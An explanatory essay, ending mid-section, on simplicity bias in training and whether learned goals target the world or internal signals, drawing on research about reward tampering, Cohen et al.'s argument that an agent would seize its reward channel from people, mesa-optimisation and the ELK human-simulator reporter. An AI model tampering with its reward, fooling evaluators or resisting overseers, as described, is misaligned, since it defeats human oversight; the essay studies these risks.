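# Simplicity bias and the kind of solution that training finds

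## What does it mean for one learned solution to be simpler than another?

Training a neural network means adjusting its numerical weights until its outputs fit a set of examples. Many different rules can fit any finite set of examples, and two rules that agree on every example can still give different outputs for an input that wasn't in training. Which rule the network learns depends on the training process as well as the data. A *solution* is the input-output rule that a trained system has learned, together with the way the system computes it. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of a training process to find simpler solutions among those that fit the data, by some stated measure of simplicity. People who work on AI safety care about this because a system can behave well throughout training while following a rule that its designers would reject, and a theory of simplicity might help predict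 which rule it will learn.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates several kinds of accident with a fictional office-cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward for an office free of messes, it might switch off its vision so that it finds none, or cover them with something opaque. In a simplified version, the robot has one camera and earns a point whenever the camera shows a clean floor. During training, nobody blocks the lens and the robot can't block it. At least three solutions then earn full reward, and nothing in the training data distinguishes them: "make the floor clean", "make the camera image look clean", and "satisfy the learned concept of clean", where the concept is whatever internal feature the network has formed to sort clean scenes from dirty ones.

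Suppose the floor is dirty and someone tapes a photograph of a spotless floor over the robot's camera lens. A robot that learned "make the floor clean" still has work to do, and the photograph gets in its way, while one that learned "make the camera image look clean" has finished. "Make the floor clean" is an *outcome-defined solution*, whose target is a state of the world outside the system, whatever sensors show or judges report. "Make the camera image look clean" is an *internally defined solution*, whose target is something the system receives or represents, such as a sensor reading, a reward record, a predicted human verdict or a learned concept.

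### Where the difference lies

Both kinds of solution consist of weights inside the network. The outcome-defined robot sees only the same pixels as the other robot, so it has to infer the state of the room with a *world model*, the part of a system that represents how its surroundings work and what state they are in. The two solutions differ in what counts as success when the image does not match the actual floor.

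*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) has a notation that makes this exact. A principal looks at the true state s and issues an inner reward u(s). The agent sees only r = d_s(u(s)), where d_s is whatever the state does to the signal on its way. When the state leaves the signal unchanged, d_s is the identity function and r equals u(s). When a photograph covers the lens, d_s is a constant function that returns the same high reward whatever the floor is like. If the signal is unchanged in every training state, more examples of the same kind will not distinguish a robot that pursues u(s) from one that pursues r.

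*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes a thought experiment by Ring and Orseau in which an agent can use a "delusion box" to alter its own observations before it receives them. If the agent scores itself on those observations, it comes to value using the box more than leaving it alone as it explores and grows more confident that the box exists.

A goal defined by a learned concept is a borderline case between internal and external goals. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) proposes that agents compute utility from the environment model they have inferred instead of from raw observations. It compares this to how people watch films, updating a model of a make-believe world while leaving their model of the real one alone. A robot built this way would treat a photograph in front of its lens as information about the lens, not the floor. Its goal is defined in terms of its own model,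 which sounds internal, but it behaves as though it cared about the floor itself.

John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* finds the same tension in human values. People want others to actually be happy, and wouldn't be satisfied with only believing it. But "happy" and "person" are latent variables, quantities that a mind infers and never directly observes, and some latent variables refer to nothing. The concept of a tree picks out a pattern that an alien could also find, while the concept of a ghost probably doesn't. A follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, suggests that for one system to track a variable that another system cares about, its estimate should correlate with the variable's true value. If it correlates only with the other system's estimate, deception becomes possible.

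The same stored concept can serve either kind of solution. Suppose some odd pattern of light drives the robot's "clean" feature to its maximum. If that counts as success, the solution is internally defined. If the robot treats the feature as an estimate that could be mistaken, and goes to check, the solution is outcome-defined, and the concept serves as a *pointer*, the extra description needed to pick out one thing that a world model already represents. Telling the two solutions apart may require a test in which the feature doesn't match the actual state of the floor. Simplicity may also have already shaped which concepts the network has available to aim at, because, as the follow-up essay notes, modellers tend to posit a latent variable when it shortens the description or makes the model faster to run.

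### Counting bits

The standard formal measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin introduced independently in the 1960s. Fix a universal machine U, a computer that can run any program. The complexity of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it:

K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x }

A string of ten thousand ones has a tiny K. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) explain in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that a loop can print the string, so apart from a fixed overhead the program needs only about 14 bits, enough to write the number 10,000. The first million binary digits of π look patternless, but a short program generates them too. Most strings have no such program, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. By this counting argument, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter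 than the string itself.

A learned rule is a function, so the same definition applies to it. K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes the function f. This length can be far smaller than the number of weights in the network suggests, because a network with a billion weights may implement a function that could be written in a page of code.

*Conditional complexity* measures what remains to be said when something else is already available:

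K(x|y) = min { l(p) : U(y, p) = x }

A photograph and its negative might each take millions of bits to describe alone, but given the photograph, the negative takes only one short instruction. This conditional description length is the relevant measure for the robot. Hutter's *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2007) lists an identity that holds up to an additive constant: K(x, y) = K(y) + K(x | y, K(y)). If y is the world model and x is the target, the description length of a whole solution is that of the world model plus that of the target given the world model. If "make the floor clean" and "make the camera image look clean" need the same world model, that large shared term cancels and only the lengths of the pointers to each target remain to be compared. They may not need the same model, since a robot that only has to produce a tidy image might get by with a cruder model of the room.

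Short programs can also be turned into probabilities. Feed the universal machine coin flips in place of a program, and ask how likely its output is to begin with x. Each program of length l(p) comes up with probability 2^(-l(p)), so the answer is the sum of these terms over all the programs that produce x. The shortest ones dominate the sum, and the result is roughly

M(x) ≈ 2^(-K(x))

This is the *universal prior*. One solution that takes ten bits more to state than another starts with about a thousandth of its probability.

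Real data are noisy, and a rule may fit them only in part. The *minimum description length* (MDL) principle handles this by charging for the errors as well. In its two-part form, which Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (2004) sets out, the best hypothesis H for data D is the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H)

where L(H) is the number of bits that state the hypothesis and L(D|H) the number of bits that state the data with the hypothesis's help. Suppose a crude rule for labelling floors takes 50 bits to state, gives each label a probability of 90 per cent and is right nine times in ten, while a careful rule takes 400 bits and is always right. The crude rule pays about 0.47 bits per label for its mistakes. On 100 labels it costs 97 bits in total and wins. On 1,000 labels it costs 519 and loses.

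All of the robot's candidate solutions fit the training data perfectly, so L(D|H) is the same for each. Adding similar data won't favor one solution over another, though it did for the floor labels. The comparison therefore depends only on L(H).

But L(H) depends on the code, and no code is the natural choice. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that a code for a network's weights must first round them to some precision, and that the precision chosen changes the trade-off between the two parts. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* that one can pick almost any prior over the weights, and that the prior determines which networks count as simple.

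### What the theory guarantees, and why experiments use stand-ins

K also seems to depend on an arbitrary choice, that of the universal machine or programming language. The *invariance theorem* limits the damage. For any two universal languages there is a constant C such that, for every x,

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C

To prove this, suppose the languages are Lisp and Java, and that we have a compiler written in Lisp that runs Java programs. Placing the compiler in front of the shortest Java program for x gives a Lisp program for x, so the Lisp complexity exceeds the Java complexity by at most the length of the compiler, which does not depend on x. The same argument works in the other direction. The fixed constant C matters less as strings get longer, but it may well exceed the gap between two particular solutions, and then the theorem does not determine which is shorter.

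The other difficulty is that K is uncomputable. If a program could compute K for any string, a slightly longer program could search through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That second program would be far shorter than a million bits, but by definition no program that short can print the string. A computer can find tighter upper bounds on K(x) by running more programs for longer, but in general there is no way to tell whether the current bound is close.

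Every experiment therefore uses a stand-in. One is the size of a file after compression with a program such as gzip. Some of the best-known work on simplicity bias in networks uses a measure based on the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, a relative of gzip's method. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use *prequential coding*, which estimates a model's description length from the excess prediction error a learner makes while it is still learning. By this measure, a simple rule is one that the learner picks up from few examples. As they note, the measure depends on the learner, because whatever is built into a learning algorithm makes some rules easier for it to learn.

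A compressor such as gzip can overestimate a string's complexity, but it can't underestimate it by more than the length of the decompressor. For example, gzip can't shorten the binary digits of π, although a short program can generate them. An experiment that measures complexity with a compressor can therefore show that a network's solution is simple, but it can't conclusively show that a rejected alternative was complex.

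Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, argues more generally that any computable method of prediction corresponds to some function that assigns description lengths, so one can always describe the method as favouring what is simple by that function. Saying that a training process "prefers simple solutions" therefore has no content without a stated measure of simplicity.

### Counting steps

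A short program can be slow. *Computational cost* is the number of steps or circuit gates that a solution uses when it runs, as distinct from the length of its description. Running time is one version:

T(p, x) = the number of steps that program p takes on input x before it halts

To check whether a number with n digits is even takes one look at the last digit; to add up its digits takes about n steps. Circuit size is the other version:

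S(f) = the smallest number of logic gates in any circuit that computes f

Checking whether a string of n bits has an odd number of ones takes a chain of n − 1 two-input exclusive-or gates. A circuit has a fixed size and does the same amount of work on every input, so it resembles a single pass through a neural network more closely than a program with loops does.

Length and speed can also go into a single measure. Levin's time-bounded complexity, in Hutter's account, adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

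Kt(x) = min { l(p) + log time(p) : U(p) = x }

A program that runs for twice as long pays one extra bit.

These measures can give very different results for the same function. For example, a rule might scramble a 20-bit input a trillion times and output the last bit of the result, with no shortcut available. One solution is a program of about 1,000 bits that does all the scrambling for each query. Another is a table of all 1,048,576 precomputed answers.

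| Measure | Scrambling program | Lookup table | Simpler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | 1,000 bits | 1,048,576 bits | program |
| Running time per query | about 10^12 steps | about 20 steps | table |
| Gates, written out as a circuit | at least 10^12 | about 3 million | table |
| Length plus log of time | about 1,040 | about 1,048,580 | program |
| Length plus time, at one bit per step | about 10^12 | about 1,048,600 | table |

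Both solutions compute the same function f, so K(f) is the same for both, at most about 1,000 bits. The measures rank the solutions differently because a solution includes the way it computes its answers. The bottom two rows show that the ranking also depends on how a measure penalizes computation. With a logarithmic penalty, the slow program still scores as much simpler, but with a penalty per step, it scores about a million times worse.

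For real networks, the question sometimes does not arise. A Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can perform in sequence in one pass. A network with a hundred layers cannot run the scrambling program in a single pass, however short that program is. Shaw and colleagues therefore use a resource-bounded version of K that counts only programs that run within given limits on time and memory. As those limits rise, this version falls towards K, again up to a constant.

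### Shortest, preferred, reached

"Training finds simple solutions" runs together three questions with separate answers.

Which solution is *shortest* depends on the candidates and the language used to describe them, not on training, so one could in principle work it out with pencil and paper.

Which solution training favours depends on how the process ranks the candidates that fit the data. For instance, engineers often add a penalty on the size of the weights, which ranks solutions by weight norm whether or not that ranking agrees with program length. There is good evidence that networks lean towards simplicity by some measures even without an explicit penalty, but the solution this lean favours may not be the one with the shortest program.

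Which solution training reaches also depends on the search. Gradient descent, the usual method, starts from random weights and takes small steps downhill on the training objective. It can settle on a worse solution if no downhill path leads from the starting weights to a better one. The robot might learn to react to pixels in its first hour and form a usable model of the room only much later. By then, the image-based solution would already be getting full reward, leaving little pressure from training to replace it.

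An experiment by Shaw and colleagues separates these questions. The researchers trained small Transformers on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. The training objective was to minimise description length, measured as the bits for the model plus the bits for the labels. They also built one solution directly, using a compiler that translates a symbolic program into Transformer weights. This network had a total of about 870 bits and got every answer right, including on strings outside the training range. Networks trained from random weights on the same objective also got every training example right, but they ended near 2.8 million bits and scored 60 per cent on the unfamiliar strings, where guessing would score about 50.

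A short solution existed, and the objective ranked it above the trained one by a factor of more than three thousand, but training did not reach it. This is one toy task, and ordinary training minimises a different objective, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about large models. The result still shows that training may not find the simplest solution, even when it rewards simplicity. In a smaller test with a two-layer network, Shaw and colleagues traced a likely cause. The short solution needs weights that cluster tightly around a few distinct values, but during training the learned distribution over weights collapsed into a single peak.

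## Does a short description favour goals about the world or goals about internal signals?

People disagree about which goals have the shorter description, mostly because they make different assumptions about which concepts the system already has. The description of "keep the floor clean" is very short if the machine already models rooms and dirt, but otherwise it has to define both and becomes much longer.

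### Pain and genetic fitness

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) made the best-known case for internal signals in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They consider a network that searches over possible plans and picks those that score well on an objective stored inside it. Training adjusts the network according to its outputs, so the stored objective can differ from the training objective as long as the outputs score well in training. They expect almost every training process to be biased towards simplicity, and they give two reasons why this bias would favour a stored objective other than the intended one.

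One reason is that many more objectives agree with the training objective on the training data than agree with it everywhere, and a larger pool is more likely to contain a very short one. But this is a reason to expect wrong goals of any kind, and many wrong goals are about the outside world. In one of their examples, a cleaning robot values the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans well in training, where the floor is the easiest source of dust, but later it vacuums the soil out of a potted plant. Its sensors work properly, and its goal is about a state of the world, though not the one its designers intended.

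Their other reason does bear on internal signals, and it relies on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection shaped human brains according to inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of their genes people leave behind, through their own children and those of relatives. Early humans couldn't discover DNA from what they saw and felt, or work out how their actions affected their fitness. To make them pursue fitness directly, the genome would have had to carry an innate model of DNA and of the many things that influence reproduction. A short description is enough for pain and food because both are directly related to the data that a brain receives.

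Hubinger and colleagues expect this extra description length to be especially large when a system's inputs contain no easy clues about the intended goal. They also note that evolution had to specify the brain through the limited information in DNA, while deep learning sets each weight directly. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about floors, cameras and cleaners, so its position is closer to that of a modern human, who can look up DNA in a textbook. Modern humans still avoid pain and mostly don't aim to spread their genes, but pain avoidance evolved long before anyone knew about DNA. Their example may therefore be better evidence about the order in which a system acquires goals and knowledge than about which goal is now shorter to state.

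### The magic box

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) starts instead with an agent that models the world very well. Cohen explains the argument step by step in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* is a shorter version for general readers.

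The agent is a reinforcement learner, which acts, receives observations and rewards, and learns which actions lead to more reward. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. The box removes the problem of measuring goodness, so any remaining problem must have another source. The designers point a camera at the box, and a program reads the number from the image and gives it to the agent as its reward.

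One might wonder why they don't just tell the agent to make the world better. Cohen's answer is that nobody has a convincing way to turn a sentence like that into a rule for choosing actions, although it may not be impossible. Until somebody finds one, a physical system has to carry the information to the agent, and this leaves the agent with at least two accounts of where its reward comes from:

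- On the *distal hypothesis*, reward equals the number that the box displays.
- On the *proximal hypothesis*, reward equals the number that the camera sees.

"Distal" means far from the agent's own computation and "proximal" means close to it. Hypotheses further along the channel are more proximal, such as the hypothesis that reward equals the number travelling down the wire after the program has read the digits. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar map to classify ways of cheating. It separates the intended reward from the observed reward, and distinguishes corrupting the information that goes into the reward program, as paper in front of the lens would, from changing the program itself. An agent could locate the source of its reward at any of the points where it could interfere.

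Past data can't separate the two hypotheses, because nothing has ever come between the box and the camera and the two numbers have always matched. To learn more, the agent has to make the numbers differ, for example by holding up a piece of paper with another number on it. As long as reward arrives through the camera, the reward will always match the number on the paper, which refutes the distal hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues write that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent."

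An agent that now maximises the number its camera records has a reason to protect the camera from everything that might interfere with it, including people. The argument rests on six assumptions. The agent must form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would, and it must plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes recognising the value of a good experiment. It must not start out finding the distal hypothesis far more plausible than the proximal one. It must lose little by experimenting. Its range of actions must be wide enough for it to seize control of its reward, and it must be able to beat weaker opponents who try to stop it.

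Simplicity matters to the third assumption, which is about relative plausibility. For an agent that weights hypotheses by description length, "far more plausible" means "many bits shorter". Cohen says in the Hear This Idea interview that whether this assumption holds can vary between agents, and even between environments for the same agent.

Cohen's example of failure is a chess program. The distal hypothesis, "I get reward when I win", is a very short addition to the rules of chess. The proximal rival would be something like "I am on planet Earth, where a computer is simulating a chess game, and I get reward when that computer scores the game as a win for me". Modelling chess doesn't require a model of Earth or of computers, so all of that adds to the length of the proximal hypothesis. It's also hard to see which pawn moves would test which hypothesis is true. A rational program would therefore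 act on the distal hypothesis without testing it.

By contrast, an agent whose work involves cameras and computers already has a model of both, so the proximal hypothesis adds very little to the length of the description.

### What a pointer costs

A toy calculation shows how little. Suppose a household robot's world model W has 2^20 variables, a little over a million. Some stand for parts of the room, some for the camera and its image, and some for the computer that records rewards. To pick out any one of them, it is enough to give its position in the list, which takes

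log₂(2^20) = 20 bits

Doubling the size of the model adds one bit to a variable's address, and a model with a trillion variables would need about 40 bits. A few variables might have shorter addresses because of their position, such as "the last one", but there are few short addresses, just as there are few short programs.

The comparison between the two goals changes when K(goal) is replaced by the conditional complexity K(goal|W). Without W, "keep the floor clean" might take 50,000 bits, because the description has to define rooms, surfaces and dirt. "Keep the image looking clean" might take 2,000, enough for some statistics of a tidy picture, which makes it 48,000 bits shorter. These figures are invented, but it is plausible that the image goal would be shorter. Given W, each goal takes about 20 bits plus a short instruction such as "keep this variable high", and the gap disappears.

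It disappears only if both solutions need W. If matching images crudely is enough to earn full reward, the 48,000 bits count.

The same way of counting description length applies to evolution and chess. The table gives invented figures for the length each goal adds to what the system has to model anyway.

| System | What it models anyway | Extra bits for the goal in the world | Extra bits for the goal in the signal |
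|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | rules of chess | 10 (a win on the board) | 10,000,000 (the computer and its surroundings) |
| Early human | body and surroundings | 50,000 (genes and inheritance) | 20 (pain) |
| Household robot with a full world model | rooms, cameras, computers | 20 (the floor) | 20 (the image) |

A short description favours whichever target the system has to model anyway. For early humans this was the internal signal, for a chess program it is the game, and for a capable general agent it is both internal signals and the outside world.

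The tie in the bottom row is only approximate. A sensible code gives short names to variables that are used often, so a variable that accounts for one reference in 32 needs only 5 bits. Sensor readings might get short names because they sit at a fixed place at the edge of the system, or the floor might get one because every cleaning plan refers to it. These differences could easily make either goal's description 15 bits shorter than the other's.

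Some goals involve more than one variable. "The floor is clean" may combine the states of several hundred tiles, although a regular combination like "every tile in this room" can be stated briefly. Specifying five unrelated variables would take about 100 bits. Other goals that people care about may not match any variable or simple combination of variables, so the description would have to build the target from other parts instead of pointing to it.

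### From bits to odds

Small gaps matter under the universal prior, where each extra bit halves a hypothesis's starting weight. If the distal hypothesis is d bits shorter than the proximal one given W, then

P(distal) / P(proximal) = 2^d

A gap of 20 bits gives odds of about a million to one. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by a ratio that depends on the data D:

new odds = 2^d × P(D | distal) / P(D | proximal)

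When the two hypotheses make the same prediction, the ratio is 1, so a million more ordinary days with the box in full view of the camera would not change the odds.

A single day with paper over the lens, by contrast, can separate the two hypotheses. Suppose the channel misreads a number once in a thousand times. If the reward follows the paper, that result had a probability of 0.999 under the proximal hypothesis and at most 0.001 under the distal one, so the odds shift towards the proximal hypothesis by a factor of about a thousand, or ten bits. Two such results roughly cancel a 20-bit advantage for the distal hypothesis, and a third makes the proximal hypothesis the favourite by about a thousand to one.

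Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, apply the same rule to AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. One hypothesis is that reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. Since that is true, they expect it to eventually dominate AIXI's beliefs. In such an agent, giving the distal hypothesis more initial weight delays this outcome but doesn't prevent it, provided the agent sees data for which the hypotheses make different predictions.

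A large enough head start might keep the agent from ever looking for such data. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen imagines an agent that finds one hypothesis a billion times more likely than the other, a head start of about 30 bits. If it cares only about its next five rewards, it shouldn't bother with a test. But if each reward is at most 1 and a test means giving up one reward, an agent that plans over ten billion rewards can gain up to ten rewards in expectation, and the test becomes worthwhile. Each time the horizon doubles, it takes one more bit of head start to keep the agent from testing. This is also why Cohen thinks short-sighted agents would be safer.

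One of the interviewers asked whether designers could deliberately put paper in front of the camera a few times during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. In Cohen's version, the designers press a button to mark a reward as wrong. The distal hypothesis stays the same, but the proximal one must now say that reward equals the number the camera sees unless someone is pressing the button. With 2^20 variables, this adds about 20 bits to point to the button and a few more for the "unless". Cohen suggests that others investigate whether designers could combine enough measures like this that the agent would never take the proximal hypothesis seriously.

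The button adds length only to the camera version. The message that a reward doesn't count must also reach the agent's computer, so the hypothesis that reward is whatever the computer finally counts as reward already covers every button press. That hypothesis stays at about 20 bits however many exceptions the designers invent. To make the scheme work, they would need to lengthen the description of the last link in the channel, which is usually the simplest part of the machine.

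So far, the agent itself has been weighing the hypotheses. The argument about pain and fitness uses the same mathematics, but there the weight 2^(−K) is a guess about which solutions training favours, and the network may not represent where its reward comes from. An example from Hubinger and colleagues shows that this difference matters in practice. In a training environment, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and training rewards the lamp. An agent that observed its rewards could tell from the delay that they come from the lamp. But training selects networks by their behaviour, and a network that maximises button presses behaves exactly like one that maximises lamplight. Selection on behaviour therefore can't favour either goal, even though the data contain enough information to tell them apart.

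Hubinger and colleagues also suggest why bad luck of this kind becomes more likely with complicated goals. If an objective takes n bits to describe, there are about 2^n shorter descriptions, and for each of these rivals designers would need to give the network a situation in which the rival scores worse than the intended objective. They conclude that ruling out the rivals gets exponentially harder as the intended objective gets longer. This may overstate the difficulty, since one situation can eliminate many rivals at once. If each new situation ruled out half of those remaining, about n situations would be enough. The rivals to worry about are those that agree with the intended goal in every situation the designers can set up. A goal defined by the last link in the reward channel is a plausible example.

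### Is prediction a simple goal?

Designers do want the system to aim at a signal in one kind of training, the first stage of training a language model, when the task is to predict the next piece of text. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that a model could learn this goal as intended because the goal is so simple, as measured essentially by K(goal|W). A good predictor needs a detailed model of the world whatever its goal. Once it has that model, it has overcome most of the difficulty of predicting text, and "minimise the prediction error" adds almost nothing to the description.

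They contrast this with "satisfy human preferences". To encode that goal directly, a model would have to contain the truth about what people prefer, which is very complicated. It could instead contain a pointer to the place in its world model where human preferences are represented, which would be shorter but might still take many bits. (A related puzzle, about whether a system that answers questions will report facts or what a person would believe, also turns on the cost of such a pointer.)

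The pointer calculation supports only part of this. "Minimise the prediction error" is incomplete until something specifies which data to predict, and in a model with 2^20 variables, picking out the data stream takes about 20 bits, the same as picking out the floor or anything else. Prediction has a short description because some variable in the world model corresponds closely to the intended target, and there may be no such variable for "human preferences".

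There is also more than one data stream to choose from. Text passes from websites through a scraper and a filter before it reaches the model. "What these websites showed between 2015 and 2022" and "whatever arrives at my input" agree on all the training data, just as the box and the camera do. Hubinger and colleagues call the process that turns the world into training data the model's "camera", and they point out that the model must somehow generalise it to cases that never came up in training, such as a world where no humans are left to collect data.

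They suspect that the simplest solution is a general one, in which the model considers every process that might be producing its inputs and weighs each by its plausibility. They don't want this solution because some of those processes are simulations, and a model that assumed its inputs came from a simulation might predict something quite different from real web pages. They want a fixed, physical camera, which takes additional bits to specify because the simulated ones must be ruled out. So even if a model is likely to learn some prediction goal, the intended one may not be the shortest such goal to describe. They suggest collecting the data as straightforwardly as possible, so that the intended camera has a short description.

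The rival they fear most is a model that predicts well only as a means to some other end. This model also needs a camera, because it has to represent that end. If the end is paperclips, it needs something that counts paperclips. They therefore think the outcome depends mainly on which camera is simpler. Such comparisons are hard to make precise, and Carlsmith complains in *Simplicity arguments for scheming* that discussions of simplicity in this area are often "problematically vague".

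Further training weakens the simplicity argument that a model is a predictor. Fine-tuning on human feedback trains a model to produce the text that would appear under some condition, such as the writer being a very helpful assistant, rather than to predict text in general. A prompt would supply that condition, but a fine-tuned model has to store it, and the description of the right sort of helpful assistant might be longer than that of an agent with a simple goal that works out what earns high reward. Hubinger and colleagues call it plausible but uncertain that a fine-tuned model is still a predictor, and their argument from simplicity applies most cleanly to models before such further training, which almost every model now used as an assistant or agent has had.

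### Systems with no stored goal

All of this assumes that the system has a goal for a pointer to specify, and Hubinger and colleagues themselves warned in 2019 that it may not. A bottle cap has no goal, but it keeps water in a bottle because a designer optimised it to. Most organisms, such as plants, run on habits that evolution selected, and a trained network might similarly run on habits that training selected.

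The interviewers from Hear This Idea raised a version of this objection with Cohen, drawing on Alex Turner's essay "Reward is not the optimization target". If you keep breeding from the dog in each litter that does a trick best, you will eventually have dogs that do the trick, without any of them needing to know about the selection. Reward may shape a network in the same way without becoming something the network pursues.

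Cohen gave two replies. The first was that "it just wants to win at chess" and "it is convinced that reward comes from winning at chess" describe the same agent. Cohen prefers the second phrasing because it makes clear how strong a built-in bias the agent must have. The second reply was that an agent facing new tasks after training, such as one unfamiliar video game after another, has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about what it should be doing. That observation arrives through a physical channel that the agent could interfere with. This argument seems right for agents that work out their task from feedback. It is weaker for a network with fixed weights that receives no reward or score after training, though Cohen says that such agents would be of limited use in some settings.

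Cohen also doubts that evolution is a good guide. Evolution is slow and selects only on lives that organisms have actually lived, so it hasn't had time to adapt human behaviour to sperm banks. A reinforcement learning system with a model of the world can practise on situations that have never occurred. Cohen therefore expects better training algorithms to discard policies that merely follow old proxies. If so, the pain example shows what weak selection does, and stronger selection might produce an agent that pursues reward itself. Reward would still be an internally defined goal, though a different one from pain, and its short description would no longer be the main reason the agent pursued it.

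The other half of the picture, the world model, has better support. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends an earlier theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. Under the theorem's conditions, any general, near-optimal agent contains enough knowledge of its environment that an outsider could approximately reconstruct that environment just by querying the agent. But this doesn't show that the knowledge is stored as a list of variables with addresses. Cohen et al. (2021) treat their agent's model as a black box because it need not contain any representation of the world's state that a person would recognise.

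A contributor to the discussion of *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* argues that for every agent with separate parts for modelling and planning, there is an equally good agent in which the two are mixed. If so, it is impossible to prove that the best agents must have separate parts. The argument doesn't show whether the mixed agent has a longer description, which matters if training favours short descriptions.

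The mathematics survives in a weaker form. A learned policy π has a complexity K(π) whether or not it contains a goal. One way to compute it may be to combine a world model, a planner and a pointer, and if so

K(π) ≤ K(W) + K(planner) + K(goal|W) + c

where c is a small constant. But this is only an upper limit, and some tangle of habits might compute the same policy in fewer bits. If the limits for a floor-directed policy and an image-directed policy differ by d bits, the true complexities may differ by much more, or in the other direction. The step from d bits to odds of 2^d is therefore safe only for systems that really do plan from a model towards a stored target.

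For other systems, one has to compare whole rules. This doesn't require finding a goal in the weights, because two rules are different whenever they give different outputs for some input. In the video game CoinRun, for example, "run to the right" and "get the coin" produce different actions once someone moves the coin. But these systems may not have a single pointer to swap. Suppose a robot runs on a thousand separate habits, each with its own trigger. To make it respond to the state of the floor instead of to images, a designer might have to rewrite every trigger, which would take 20,000 bits at 20 bits each. The robot would also need a model, which its old habits didn't require, to infer the facts about the room that the new triggers refer to. In a system like that, a short description can still strongly favour the signal, for much the same reason that it favoured pain.

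## Is it simpler to report the truth or to report what a person would believe?

A 20-bit pointer works only if the world model has a variable that matches the target. A trained network may instead hold the same facts in an unfamiliar form. Reporting them in human terms would then require a translation, which could take far more than 20 bits. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, examines whether training would find that translation or a different solution that gives the same answers in training.

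Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the *predictor*, takes recent camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record next. People rate these predicted videos, and the system searches for actions that lead to a highly rated video. Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge only by the video. Some sequence might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and the video would still look perfect.

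A predictor that gets that video right must represent the swap or the screen somewhere, because the picture depends on it. That representation is the latent knowledge in the report's title. To extract it, Christiano and colleagues add a *reporter*, a second output that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A person has to understand only the question. Cotra explained in the discussion of ARC's announcement of the report that a thief might use technology no human could understand, but people would still understand that the diamond was gone.

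Nobody can supply reliable answers for cases in which people are fooled. The reporter therefore trains on cases that people can judge, for instance ones in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. At least two reporters would do perfectly on such cases:

- The *direct translator* works out the answer from the predictor's own variables. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it lies inside the vault.
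- The *human simulator* takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

When a thief has faked the camera's view well enough to fool people, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. The direct translator is an outcome-defined solution, while the human simulator is internally defined, since its target is a predicted human verdict. The simulator need not be trying to deceive anyone. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out that such a reporter works out its own answer, much as a person would, and that this may be simpler than extracting the answer from the predictor.

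### Better answers

More training data of the same kind can favour the simulator but not the translator, because the simulator reproduces people's predictable mistakes and the translator doesn't. Suppose each reporter gives its answers a probability of 99.9 per cent. Under the minimum description length principle, each mistaken label then adds about 10 bits to the translator's total description length and almost nothing to the simulator's. If the translator itself took 10,000 fewer bits to describe, about 1,000 such mistakes would cancel that advantage.

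Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling mistakes aside because they see several ways to reduce them, such as penalising an answer only when people are confident that another is better. They worry more about what happens when the labels are perfect.

One idea is to have the person who planned the tampering write the labels. Say the camera has a hundred software flaws that a human might think of, and the planner exploits number 9. A reporter that simulates an observer who never thinks of number 9 would wrongly call the scene normal, and training would penalise it. But a reporter that simulates an observer who checks for all hundred flaws would get the answer right. Giving the human labellers AI assistants has the same weakness, because the reporter can simulate a person with assistants. That reporter would fail only when the tampering relies on something that even the best-informed labeller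 doesn't understand, and no label could reveal that failure.

So we may not be able to tell the two reporters apart by their answers alone. Christiano and colleagues therefore turn to penalties on the reporter itself, starting with a penalty on complexity.

### Counting the bits in each reporter

To make the comparison definite, they assume that the predictor, W, and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables whose links show how each depends on others. Both reporters can read W without adding to their own length, so the relevant lengths are conditional on W.

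The human simulator has to contain the person's whole model, including how each concept bears on the others, plus a procedure for drawing inferences in that model and the address of the predicted video in W:

K(simulator|W) ≈ H + I + A

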